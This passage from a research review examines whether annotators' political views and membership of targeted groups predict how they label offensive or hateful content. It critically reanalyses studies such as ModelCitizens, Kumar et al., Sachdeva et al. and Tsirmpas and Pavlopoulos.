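Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, came closest to properly testing the direction prediction. They used 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, including 600 that mentioned guns and 600 that mentioned abortion. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents.

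One comment said that Trump and everyone else associated with "the insurrection" should be in prison. Republicans found it offensive, while Democrats and independents did not. Another comment, which contained no swearing, complained that diversity means fewer white people and "White shaming". Democrats found it offensive, but Republicans did not. One party being stricter overall cannot explain both results. Republicans were also slightly stricter about swearing, marking 94% of the comments that contained one common swearword as offensive, compared with 88% for Democrats.

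Weerasooriya and colleagues chose these comments as illustrations, however, and did not count how often each party took offence at attacks on itself. Their removal figures are suggestive, but the differences are small. Republicans wanted to remove 26% of the gun comments that offended them, and Democrats 23%. For abortion comments, the figures were 21% and 23%. Because different comments offended each party, these percentages describe different sets of comments. Agreement between groups also depended on the issue. Independents agreed considerably with Republicans about abortion comments but hardly at all about gun comments, which is hard to explain if the groups differ only in strictness.

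The participants also predicted what people of other political identities would find offensive. Democrats and independents agreed with each other about what would offend Republicans more than any other pair of groups agreed about the remaining group, but their predictions were poor. A panel without Republicans could therefore label consistently what offends Republicans, even though few Republicans would accept the labels.

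Studies of moderation disagree on whether people favour their own political side. Kubin, von Sikorski and Gray, in *Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false*, found that the material people choose to censor often comes from political opponents. Theocharis and colleagues report that Munzert and others found in an experiment that Americans tolerated more hate from people who shared their ideology and were quicker to defend those people when they were attacked, whereas Pradel and others found minimal evidence of partisan bias.

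If one political side is stricter than the other overall, that is enough to explain the preference gap over false headlines and the ten-country survey. It could also explain the misogynistic tweets, perhaps in combination with carelessness. For the election posts, strictness must also vary by label, since conservatives used "hate speech" more and "speculation" less, but it need not vary by target. Party promotion, Munzert's result and the contrasting YouTube comments can be explained only if the effect of ideology depends on the content. Of these three, only the YouTube comments involve annotators labelling offence, and that evidence is a handful of examples. Weerasooriya and colleagues have published each annotator's ratings, so researchers could record whom each comment attacks and count how often annotators from each party flag attacks on their own side.

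## Members and non-members of the targeted group as annotators

Republicans took offence at a YouTube comment attacking Trump and his associates, and Democrats did not. We might expect a similar pattern for ethnicity, religion and sexuality, with in-group annotators (members of the group that a text is about) seeing more harm in the text than out-group annotators. Naturalisation is one reason to expect this, because people can most easily overlook a common prejudice when it is not about them. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), a study of language models given personas, hypothesises that in-group annotators will flag ambiguous texts to protect their group and that out-group annotators will miss subtle hate.

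### Missed and amplified harm

The dataset in *ModelCitizens* allows a direct test. *ModelCitizens* takes 2,520 statements about eight groups from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minorities, designed for work on implicit hate. It then uses GPT-4o to invent Reddit conversations around each statement, some hostile and some benign. After the implausible conversations were dropped, 4,302 versions with a conversation remained, which together with the original statements makes 6,822 items.

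The 828 annotators, all living in the United States, gave about 40,000 ratings. Three in-group and three out-group annotators rated each item from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and a score above 3 counted as toxic. They saw the posts first without conversations and later with them. For example, annotators rated how harmful the post "lesbian is a sexual identity, not a sexual behavior" was to the LGBTQ+ community.

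A post counts as missed harm when the in-group labels it toxic and the out-group does not, and as amplified harm when only the out-group labels it toxic. Using these names presumes that the in-group's label is correct. The table gives each as a percentage of posts.

| Group the post is about | Missed, post alone | Amplified, post alone | Missed, with conversation | Amplified, with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
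| Asian people | 19.6 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Black people | 6.1 | 28.3 | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| Jewish people | 8.7 | 16.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 |
| Latino people | 15.2 | 14.2 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 13.4 | 21.7 | 10.5 | 29.6 |
| Mexican people | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| Muslims | 9.3 | 12.3 | 21.2 | 9.9 |
| Women | 4.0 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 15.9 |
| Average | 10.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 14.9 |

In-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of posts overall. That sounds like a wide gap between communities, but chance could produce nearly all of it. Krippendorff's alpha averaged about 0.36 across the eight groups. If two people's ratings of the same post correlate at 0.36, the averages of two panels of three correlate at (3 × 0.36) / (1 + 2 × 0.36) = 0.63. Two such panels that each call 40% of posts toxic, as these annotators roughly did, would disagree on about 27% of posts even if everyone came from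 the same community. (This assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed.)

However, random disagreements would split evenly between missed and amplified harm, so an imbalance is better evidence. When annotators saw the post alone, out-group annotators amplified harm more often than they missed it, by 22 percentage points for posts about Black people, 9 for women, and 8 each for LGBTQ+ and Jewish people. They clearly missed harm more often than they amplified it only for posts about Asian people, by 14 points. For the other three groups, the two rates were close.

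The expectation that members of a targeted group would see more harm than non-members failed for more groups than it held for. ToxiGen's statements should have favored it, because they tend to imply harm, and non-members should be more likely to overlook implied harm.

The invented conversations nearly removed the two largest imbalances. For posts about Black people, amplified harm fell from 28.3% to 13.3% and missed harm rose from 6.1% to 17.1%. For posts about Asian people, the two rates became almost equal. Without a conversation, annotators have to imagine who is speaking and why, and in-group and out-group annotators may have imagined different speakers. But the imbalance for posts about LGBTQ+ people more than doubled, and a new one appeared for posts about Muslims, which now showed more missed harm. The conversations may also have changed what the posts meant, since GPT-4o wrote some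 of them to be hostile.

The in-group panels may have been small. Every published percentage for the Black in-group annotators is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests there were only 32 of them, including 31 Christians and 11 LGBTQ+ people. In a pool that size, a few lenient raters could noticeably increase amplified harm.

### Why outsiders might see more harm

Outsiders may misunderstand how members of a group talk. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared in-group and out-group readings of emotion in 875 texts. In-group annotators saw more of every emotion except disgust, which out-group annotators saw more often in texts with a lot of African American English. This may contribute to the over-flagging of that dialect. Reclaimed words could mislead outsiders in the same way. Neither explains much of the disagreement in *ModelCitizens*, because a language model wrote the posts and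 most of them are about a group rather than examples of how its members talk.

The dataset's creators suggest instead that Americans have become more sensitive about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews, which leads outsiders to overestimate harm. An annotator anxious not to seem prejudiced might flag anything doubtful. This explanation fits the ratings for several groups, but it fits those for Asian people only if Americans are less sensitive about them, which nobody measured. A general wish to appear unprejudiced also does not explain why adding a conversation removed the imbalance for Black people but increased it for LGBTQ+ people.

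Another possible explanation is the wording of the question. Annotators rated how harmful a post was *to the group*, so in-group annotators could consult their own reaction, while out-group annotators had to predict someone else's. People are poor at this kind of prediction, as Weerasooriya and colleagues found when they asked participants what would offend supporters of other parties. An unsure annotator who thinks missing real harm is worse than raising a false alarm will flag too many posts.

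CDA could have predicted some of this. Members' resources include knowledge of how people speak, so outsiders should misread dialect and reclaimed words. The context model includes the annotator's role, so annotators should label differently when predicting another group's reaction than when reporting their own, although the theory does not predict in which direction. Naturalisation did predict a direction, but for single posts the prediction clearly held only for Asian people.

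CDA can explain the other results only after the fact. A critical discourse analyst could say that anti-racism is also an ideology and that the out-group annotators shared it, or that Black annotators had naturalised some prejudices about Black people and so failed to notice them. Either might be true, but the researchers did not measure annotators' beliefs. Without such a measure, CDA can accommodate missed harm, amplified harm or an even split, which is the circularity Stubbs warned about.

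### Comments written by people

In-group annotators were slightly more inclined than other annotators to see hate in human-written posts. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) used about 136,000 labels that some 8,500 annotators had given to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. For each of 29 identities, they compared annotators who shared the target's identity with annotators who did not, on the same posts. The labels differed significantly for 16 identities, and in-group annotators saw more hate for ten of these and less for six. Giorgi and colleagues call this a mild tendency, and it is very mild, since 16 coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about 45% of the time.

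They also measured the intensity of each difference by subtracting the number of disagreements in which the in-group's label was more lenient from the number in which it was harsher, then dividing by the total number of disagreements. The result can range from −1 to 1, and most of the significant differences were no larger than 0.25 in either direction. The same formula gives about −0.65 for Black people and 0.57 for Asian people on the single posts in *ModelCitizens*. The comparison is rough because the two datasets used different rating scales, but it suggests that the large imbalances may be limited to short machine-written statements.

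Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) also found small average differences in an earlier study, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* They recruited separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and control raters who belonged to neither group. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, producing 382,500 annotations. The researchers sampled a third of the comments from those mentioning African Americans, a third from those mentioning LGBTQ people and a third from those mentioning neither.

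Control raters' odds of calling a comment an identity attack were 0.905 times those of LGBTQ raters and 0.942 times those of African American raters. If the LGBTQ pool flagged 10% of comments as identity attacks, the control pool would have flagged about 9.1%. African American raters were slightly less likely than control raters to call a comment an insult, and the two pools did not differ significantly on toxicity.

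These figures may understate the effect of membership, because they cover all the comments and most did not concern the rater's own group. All the raters had also passed a screening test that explained their wrong answers, which probably made the pools' standards more similar.

The average toxicity ratings of a specialised pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments, and each pool gave the higher rating about equally often. One sarcastic comment said a suspect was "not brown enough" to be called a terrorist. All five control raters marked it toxic, but none of the African American raters did. Another comment pointed out that a killer was black and his victims were white, and ended with "Jus' sayin'". All five African American raters marked it toxic, but no control rater did.

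The sarcastic comment mocks a double standard, while the other insinuates something about Black people. CDA can explain both, because readers need background knowledge to get the point of either. It would also have predicted the direction of each gap if someone had classified the comments first. But Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, and with only five raters per pool, some extreme splits will occur by chance.

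### Disagreement within a community

Comparing in-group with out-group labels can make a community seem to hold a single view. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, examined how far community members agree about reclaimed slurs. They chose the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a slur for women), and recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. For each slur, six or nine members of the relevant community labelled 100 posts.

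Annotators decided whether the slur was derogatory and whether its use was reclaimed. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who would want each post reported with its identity-attack score from Perspective API. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, and the gap from Perspective is the average difference between that share and the score, both of which range from 0 to 1.

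| | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: is it derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Agreement: report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Agreement: report it, if the author is not? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Labels in favour of reporting, author in the group | 24% | 29% | 41% |
| Labels in favour of reporting, author not in the group | 54% | 56% | 56% |
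| Gap from Perspective, author in the group | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Gap from Perspective, author not in the group | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Agreement was low on every question. When annotators imagined that an outsider had used the n-word, pairs of them gave the same answer about 47% of the time, slightly less than chance. This could happen if some annotators would report any use by an outsider and others would report hardly any. In the test model, these annotators would differ in strictness.

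These results are strong evidence against inferring how someone will label a text from their group membership. They are compatible with van Dijk's view that social position affects how people read a text through their beliefs and experiences. In interviews with seven of the annotators, a trans participant who counted as an in-group annotator for the f-word said they did not reclaim it because they thought of it as belonging more to gay men. Another interviewee had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common than the n-word.

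But low agreement also has simpler causes. The annotators saw the posts without profiles or conversations, and one recognised a reference to Beyoncé in a post that another thought was nonsense. Some uses of the f-word meant cigarettes, and at least one use of the b-word meant a dog. The annotators had no training, and some spoke English as a second language. Chance and colleagues did not measure the annotators' beliefs on a scale, so they could not test whether those beliefs predicted the labels.

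The supposed author's identity had a clearer effect. The same annotators said they would report more than twice as many posts containing the n-word if the author were an outsider as they would if the author were Black. Van Dijk's theory predicts this, since a context model includes who is speaking. But asking about both kinds of author for every post may have exaggerated the difference by hinting that the answers should differ.

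For the n-word, Perspective's scores came much closer to the labels for out-group authors. But Perspective never scored an n-word post below 0.40, and any system that scores all such posts highly will be closer to annotators who report 54% of them than to annotators who report 24%, so the closer match doesn't show that Perspective had learned an out-group view. For the f-word, its scores were about equally far from the labels for in-group and out-group authors. Telling a system about the author may not solve the problem. Chance and colleagues report that models in an earlier study, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender Queer Dialect Bias*, over-flagged harmless uses of LGBTQ+ slurs even when given information about who was speaking.

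*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, October 2026) reports an experiment that separates group membership from what annotators have in mind. In it, 104 people rated posts about immigration, religion or gender. The researchers recruited half of them for relevant personal experience, such as having migrated, and wrote the posts so that their experience would plausibly change how they read them. This experience made no significant difference to the harm ratings.

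Some annotators first talked with a chatbot about their own lives and received a short written summary. Their average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for those who skipped the conversation, and they agreed with one another less (an alpha of 0.07 versus 0.11). In 51% of a sample of their written explanations, they appealed to their own experience, group or familiarity with a kind of talk, up from 21%.

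We would expect this from van Dijk's account, since the mental models he describes draw on personal memories as well as group attitudes. Annotators may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to find more harm. That would explain the higher ratings better than the lower agreement, because annotators who follow the same hint should agree more. But both alphas are close to zero, and the difference between them is small.

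### Classifiers trained on in-group labels

If in-group and out-group annotators differ consistently, classifiers trained on their labels should differ too. *ModelCitizens* trained an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, separately on each set of labels and tested it on 669 posts. Accuracy rose from 64.3% before training to 72.3% with out-group labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of both groups and 75.2% with in-group labels.

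The researchers conclude that in-group labels may be more reliable. However, they used in-group labels as the correct answers in the test, which favors the model trained on such labels. Even so, that model got only about two more posts right than the model trained on the combined labels, and about 19 more than the model trained on out-group labels. Out-group annotators' labels matched the in-group's on 72.5% of the dataset, and the model trained on out-group labels matched them about as often. The small gap between the models also fits the earlier calculation. Training on thousands of labels averages out much of the chance disagreement, so the gap should have been larger if the two groups had consistently disagreed on a quarter of posts.

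Existing tools did worse, with Perspective matching the in-group labels on 58.6% of test posts and OpenAI's moderation service on 63.6%. Both tools erred mainly by not flagging posts that the in-group considered toxic. *ModelCitizens* suggests that too much reliance on out-group labels could be the cause, but this does not fit the errors well, because out-group annotators more often flagged posts that the in-group considered harmless.

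Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pool's labels and measured the probability that it would score a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detection, this probability was 0.79 for the classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels, 0.75 for the control pool's and 0.71 for the African American pool's. The order reversed on ordinary news comments, where the probabilities were 0.87, 0.90 and 0.91 respectively. Raters from outside the specialised pools supplied the correct answers for both tests, so neither shows which classifier best reflects the views of the people under attack.

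The control classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.52 to a comment that supported "the LGBT cause" and objected to calling gay marriage a sin. The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels gave it 0.12. A comment listing homicide figures by race scored 0.18 with the control classifier and 0.39 with the one trained on African American raters' labels.

The researchers also checked whether each classifier could tell harmless sentences with an identity term from toxic sentences without one. The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did better than the control classifier with "queer", "homosexual" and "Muslim", and slightly better with "gay". The one trained on African American raters' labels did better than the control with "Muslim" but worse with "gay" and "queer". A team that recruits annotators from one targeted group therefore cannot assume their labels will make a classifier fairer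 to another group.

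## How well group membership predicts one person's label

Members of the same community often disagree about slurs, and the average differences between rater pools tend to be small, so knowing someone's group may tell us little about how that person will label a comment. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected one of the largest datasets for checking this in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", going by their own view. The researchers chose many comments that were likely to divide people, and all five raters agreed on only 15% of them.

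### Group averages and individuals

Kumar and colleagues counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as a flag and modelled how often each participant flagged comments. The odds of flagging are the probability that a person flags a comment divided by the probability that they don't. An odds ratio compares these odds for two groups, holding the other recorded characteristics constant. The last column of the table converts the ratios into percentages, assuming that the comparison group flags 30% of comments.

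| Participant | Compared with | Odds ratio | Comments flagged, if the comparison group flags 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers religion very important | Considers it not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic comments | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Belongs to an ethnic minority | Does not | 1.13 | 33% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (n.s.) | 31% |
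| Holds law enforcement most responsible for dealing with toxic comments | Holds the sender most responsible | 2.07 | 47% |

Chance is a very poor explanation for most of these differences. The estimate for LGBTQ+ participants, for example, is about 25 times its standard error. But knowing a person's group doesn't change the best guess about whether they will flag a comment we haven't seen. LGBTQ+ participants flag 41% of comments in this example, so the best guess is that a given LGBTQ+ participant will not flag it, and the best guess is the same for everyone else. Group membership here explains less than 1% of the variance in labels.

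Group membership would help predict a person's label for comments that close to half of people flag. If 45% of non-LGBTQ+ people flag a comment, the odds ratio implies that 57% of LGBTQ+ people do, so the best guess for an LGBTQ+ person changes from not flagging it to flagging it.

People also differ within each group. If individuals' flagging rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in both groups, a randomly chosen LGBTQ+ participant would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen other participant only about 65% of the time. Assuming that a particular person behaves like the group's average is an ecological fallacy, which Robinson described in 1950.

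Conservatives and liberals flagged comments almost equally often, but this does not necessarily count against CDA, because the model measures only how often people flag comments overall. Ruth and Daniel would have the same flagging rate despite their opposite politics. If the comments in this dataset attack both political sides about equally, the direction prediction implies an odds ratio close to 1. The model also adjusts for religion, which may account for some of the political difference.

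The largest ratio in the table is for participants' beliefs about who is most responsible for dealing with toxic comments, which they stated before rating any. This gives the belief prediction some support, but the belief is about moderation rather than the groups under attack, so it may mostly reflect how strict a participant is.

Kumar and colleagues also tried to fit Perspective API to different people by changing the score above which a comment counts as toxic. With one threshold for everyone, accuracy was 37%. Setting separate thresholds by age group raised it to 44%, while setting them by politics left it at 37% and setting them by race lowered it slightly. A threshold for each participant gave an average accuracy of 68%, which the researchers report as an 86% improvement.

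That figure makes individual tuning look better than it is. The researchers do not report testing the personal thresholds on new comments, and with about 20 comments per person, a threshold can fit chance patterns in the ratings as well as the person's preferences. The 37% is also a poor baseline, because the researchers did not choose the thresholds behind it to maximise accuracy. Their precision and accuracy figures imply that giving every comment the more common label would have been right about 60% of the time.

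### Models that know who is labelling

A better test is whether a model predicts new labels more accurately when given information about the annotator. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tried this with 5,002 of Kumar's participants. They started with one language model shared by all annotators and a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They then inserted a layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, which the group's members shared. Extra layers can improve a model whatever they represent, so the researchers also built a version that assigned annotators to groups at random.

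The predictions were scored with macro F1. The F1 score for toxic comments combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of toxic comments it catches, and macro F1 averages this with the equivalent score for non-toxic comments. The group layers did not significantly improve predictions for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For 18- to 24-year-olds, the score rose from 59.4 to 60.4 out of 100 with the group layers, but it rose to 60.5 with randomly assigned groups.

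The paper states that 70% of the labels in this sample were toxic. That is hard to reconcile with the original data, in which 53% of comments received "not at all toxic" ratings from at least three of their five raters, so at most 68% of the ratings could be toxic. The researchers probably swapped the two labels, which would not affect macro F1.

Every version of this model had learned from each annotator's own labels. The experiment therefore shows that these groups add nothing to the prediction when the model has someone's past labels, but it doesn't show whether they would help with an annotator whose labels the model hasn't seen. The researchers also left out politics, although Kumar's participants had reported it.

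Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, went further by comparing group information with individual information directly. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict each person's rating from one of four inputs:

- the text alone
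- the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education
- the text and an identification number for the annotator
- the text, the number and the four attributes

When the model was tested on new texts rated by annotators it had seen in training, including the annotators' age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little on all five tasks. Including each annotator's identification number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the number made no substantial difference. When the annotators were also new, none of these additions helped noticeably. A new annotator's number carries no information, but the attributes should have helped if the model had learned how they relate to ratings.

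To find out why the attributes had helped with familiar annotators, the researchers separated people with common combinations of attributes from people with unique ones. In the sentiment data, 86 annotators were white women in their fifties with some college education, but only one was a Black man in his sixties who had not finished high school. The attributes improved predictions most for people with unique profiles and did not consistently improve them for people with common ones. A unique profile had apparently identified the person, as a name would. Nearly all the improvement, including most of what seemed to come from demographics, therefore came from knowing which person had given the label.

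Group membership may still matter despite these results. The model learned from few people, as few as 86 for the safety ratings when it was tested on new annotators. Most of those people belonged to several groups, and a small average difference between groups would be hard to detect. Few of the tasks concerned attacks on particular groups, where membership should matter according to CDA. Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledge that people with rare profiles may have unusual experiences that affect how they read.

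*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports better results with a model that predicts individual ratings and uses information about which group a text targets. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, demographic information improved that model's predictions, while annotators' identification numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. They suggest that differences in the datasets or the models' designs might explain the conflicting results. The model's use of the target could be part of the reason, because an annotator's group may matter for some targets and not others.

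The improvement from annotator identification numbers is not evidence for CDA either. A model that can recognise an annotator can learn that this person is strict and flags nearly everything, which may have nothing to do with ideology. It can also learn personal tastes, careless habits and political beliefs without distinguishing between them. Van Dijk would expect individuals to differ, but he would also expect people who share an ideology to resemble one another. Neither experiment could test for this resemblance, since neither included politics or measured beliefs.

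Annotators' inconsistency also limits how accurately their labels can be predicted. If each person has a settled view on a yes-or-no question and departs from it at random with probability e, two answers from the same person to that question match with probability (1 − e)² + e². This probability is about 0.75 in the research on inconsistency that Xu and Jurgens cite, so e is about 0.15. Even a model that correctly predicted everyone's settled view would then match only about 85% of single labels.

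### Attributing polarised ratings to groups

Group membership might still explain why particular comments split annotators into opposing camps. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos devised a test for this that starts with a measure called normalised distance from unimodality (nDFU). The measure is 0 when ratings have a single peak and approaches 1 when they have two equally tall, separate peaks.

Suppose five women and five men rate a comment from 1 to 5. Four of the women choose 1 and the other chooses 2, while four of the men choose 5 and the other chooses 4. The counts for ratings 1 to 5 are then 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. If the ratings had a single peak, the counts would never rise moving away from the highest count. Here the largest rise between adjacent ratings is 3, and dividing it by the highest count, 4, gives an nDFU of 0.75. Among the women alone or the men alone, nDFU is 0, so gender appears to explain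 the split.

But small groups can look united by chance. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore repeatedly divide a comment's annotators at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, and average the nDFU of these random groups. Averaging over comments gives an expected value, P_exp. They also average the nDFU within the real group over the comments, which gives P_obs. Their score, called apunim, is

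apunim = (P_obs − P_exp) / (1 − P_exp)

They calculate nDFU separately for each comment because pooling ratings from different comments can cancel out opposite splits. Pooling Ruth and Daniel's ratings of the two comments in the test model would have this effect.

The paper appears to explain the score backwards. It says that a positive score means the group disagrees with other annotators, and a negative score means its members disagree among themselves. But the formula implies that a positive score means a group is more divided than a random group of the same size. In the example, random groups of five have an average nDFU of 0.54 and the women have 0, so the women's score is (0 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about −1.2, even though they agree with one another and disagree with the men. That score is also below −1, which the paper gives as the minimum. The software's own guide, apunim's *Module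 Documentation*, describes a positive score as "increased polarization due to group differences", which doesn't settle which explanation is right.

The table gives some of the scores. DICES-350 and DICES-990 are two sets of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. Asterisks mark scores that the researchers found statistically significant.

| Annotators | DICES-350 | DICES-990 | Sap and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
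|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | −0.043* | 0.091* | not reported | 0.207* |
| White | −0.020 | −0.120* | 0.000 | −0.044 |
| Men | −0.019 | 0.028* | 0.091* | 0.042 |
| Women | 0.022 | −0.025* | −0.244* | −0.037 |

The scores in Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos vary too much between datasets to support their conclusion that ethnicity and gender consistently cause polarisation. African American annotators have a negative score in one dataset and positive scores in two others, so whichever way the sign is read, they were unusually united in some datasets and unusually divided in others. Gender was significant in only two of the four datasets. Most of the scores are close to 0.

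The largest score in the Kumar data, 0.53, is for transgender annotators and is based on only 31 annotations. nDFU needs at least three ratings from a group on a comment, so these annotations cover at most ten comments. The sample also included a few comments with far more than five ratings, one with 650. The researchers think these are probably data errors but kept them in this analysis, where they could strongly affect the scores of rare groups.

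The paper also contains reporting errors. The main table lists 72,103 comments for DICES-350 and 43,050 for DICES-990. According to the appendix, DICES-350 has 350 conversations with 123 ratings each, or 43,050 ratings, and DICES-990 has 990 conversations with about 73 ratings each, or about 72,100 ratings. The main table therefore confuses ratings with comments and swaps the two rows. The oldest annotators in DICES-990 have a significant score of −0.046 in the main results and a non-significant 0.019 in the appendix. The paper also gives the size of the Kumar sample as 60,000 comments in one place and 20,000 in another.

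The significance test is another weakness. A permutation test would count how many random divisions produce a score as extreme as the real one, but the researchers dropped it because it took too long to run. They instead used a t-test on 100 random divisions, which, as they describe it, tests whether the real score differs from the *average* random score. Before any correction for multiple tests, an ordinary random division would come out as significant about five times in six. Most real groups did not, so the software may do something different from what they describe, but the p-values are hard to interpret.

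Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also report "inherent polarization", which no grouping of the annotators present can explain. They test a comment for it by searching the possible groups of three or more annotators for the one with the lowest nDFU, then checking whether even that group is polarised. They found comments with this polarization in the Kumar data and in the posts from Sap and colleagues, but not in DICES.

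This difference follows from the number of annotators. If seven people choose between three answers, at least three must agree, and those three have an nDFU of 0. Each DICES conversation has at least 69 ratings and the safety questions have three possible answers, so inherent polarisation is impossible there. Five annotators using a five-point scale can produce it with ratings of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5. The researchers partly recognise this, suggesting that a relevant group may be missing when a comment has few annotators. But three people who happen to agree need not share anything else, so a result of 0 does not show that a social group explains the disagreement, and a result above 0 does not rule out a social cause.

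The researchers analyzed political leaning only in the Kumar data. Conservatives scored 0.055, independents −0.061 and liberals −0.042, and none of these was significant. They did not test politics or the belief scales in the data from Sap and colleagues, where both had predicted ratings. Their results therefore provide very little evidence for or against the belief prediction.

The scores for religion are more suggestive. They rose steadily from −0.107 among non-religious annotators to 0.060 among those who considered religion very important, although only the first was significant. By the formula, that first score means non-religious annotators agreed with one another more than a random group would. We would expect this if they shared relevant beliefs, but nobody measured those beliefs.

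### Separating strictness from sensitivity to a target

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested whether an annotator's group matters more for some targets than for others. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 50,070 comments rated by 11,143 annotators (*Rating the Raters*, 2026). About four people rated each comment (*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, 2026), answering ten questions such as whether it insulted a group, dehumanised it or called for violence against it.

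Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates the difficulty of an exam question from the ability of the person who answers it. Sachdeva and colleagues used it to separate how hateful a comment is from how strict its annotator is:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that an annotator chooses answer k, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next milder answer. The hatefulness of the comment is θ. The difficulty of the question is δ, which is higher for genocide than for insult because fewer comments are that extreme. The annotator's reluctance to give high ratings is α, and τ_k accounts for some answers being rarer than others. In the earlier test model, θ corresponds to the harm of the post and −α to strictness.

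The researchers then estimated α twice for each annotator, once from comments attacking Black people and once from comments attacking white people. The annotator's lean is the second estimate minus the first. Someone equally strict about both sets of comments has a lean of 0, and a positive lean means greater sensitivity to attacks on Black people. The lean isolates the interaction between annotator and content that CDA predicts.

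Among the 4,276 people who had rated both kinds of comment, the median lean was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators. This means a typical Black annotator's odds of choosing a higher answer were 1.42 times as great when the target was Black as when it was white. For a typical white annotator, they were 0.97 times as great. In a separate analysis of eight racial groups, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were significantly more sensitive to attacks on their own group. Latino annotators were not, although they gave plenty of ratings.

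Leans varied widely within both racial groups, and most annotators had no significant lean when the researchers tested them individually. Part of the reason is that the 4,276 annotators gave only 7,333 ratings to comments attacking white people, fewer than two each on average. A person's measured lean may therefore depend on a single unusual comment, which makes it hard to tell people with no lean from people whose lean the researchers could not detect.

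Annotators' leans also differed by political ideology, with liberals more sensitive than conservatives to attacks on Black people. The p-value was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, against 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for race. A smaller p-value doesn't by itself mean a larger difference, because it also depends on how many people are in each group. But the researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks annotators by lean and produces a statistic, H, that we can recover from the p-value. With N annotators, the share of the variance in ranks that lies between groups is

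H / (N − 1)

The H statistic is about 15 for race and 69 for ideology. If nearly all 4,276 annotators were in both tests, race explains about 0.3% of the variance in leans and ideology about 1.6%.

Ideology and race each explain a tiny share of the variance, and both shares would probably be larger if the researchers had measured each person's lean from more comments. Because the same noise affects both, the comparison is more informative than their size. Ideology's share is larger, which favours the belief prediction, because calling oneself liberal or conservative is closer to stating a belief than reporting one's race is. But some of that difference may come from group sizes. If Black annotators were a small part of the sample, race could not explain much of the total variance even if they differed considerably from white annotators.

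Sachdeva and colleagues also compared comments attacking liberals with comments attacking conservatives, and ideology was again the annotator characteristic most clearly associated with leans. They report that annotators' greater sensitivity to attacks on their own group extends beyond race. This comparison is better evidence for the direction prediction than a few YouTube comments, because strictness cannot produce a difference in leans.

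Group membership therefore predicts average labels, particularly when researchers account for whom a comment attacks, but it predicts one person's label poorly. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest using leans to decide which annotators' work to examine more closely, and recommend that white annotators move towards the sensitivity of minority annotators where necessary. Choosing annotators for this by race would be inefficient because the groups' leans overlap so much. It would also require someone to decide that the minority annotators' reading is right, even though Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because they think hate speech labels have no clear ground truth.

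There is less evidence that beliefs predict labels better than group membership does, but several findings point that way. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, Jiang and others trained language models on labels of sexism and misogyny and found that attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. The racial beliefs that Sap and colleagues measured explained far more of the variance in ratings of anti-Black posts than any group in this section explains, but those were average ratings, not single labels. A fair comparison would test whether a model predicts the labels of an annotator it hasn't seen before better from their answers to a belief questionnaire or from their age, gender, race and education.

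## Safety ratings of chatbot conversations in the DICES dataset

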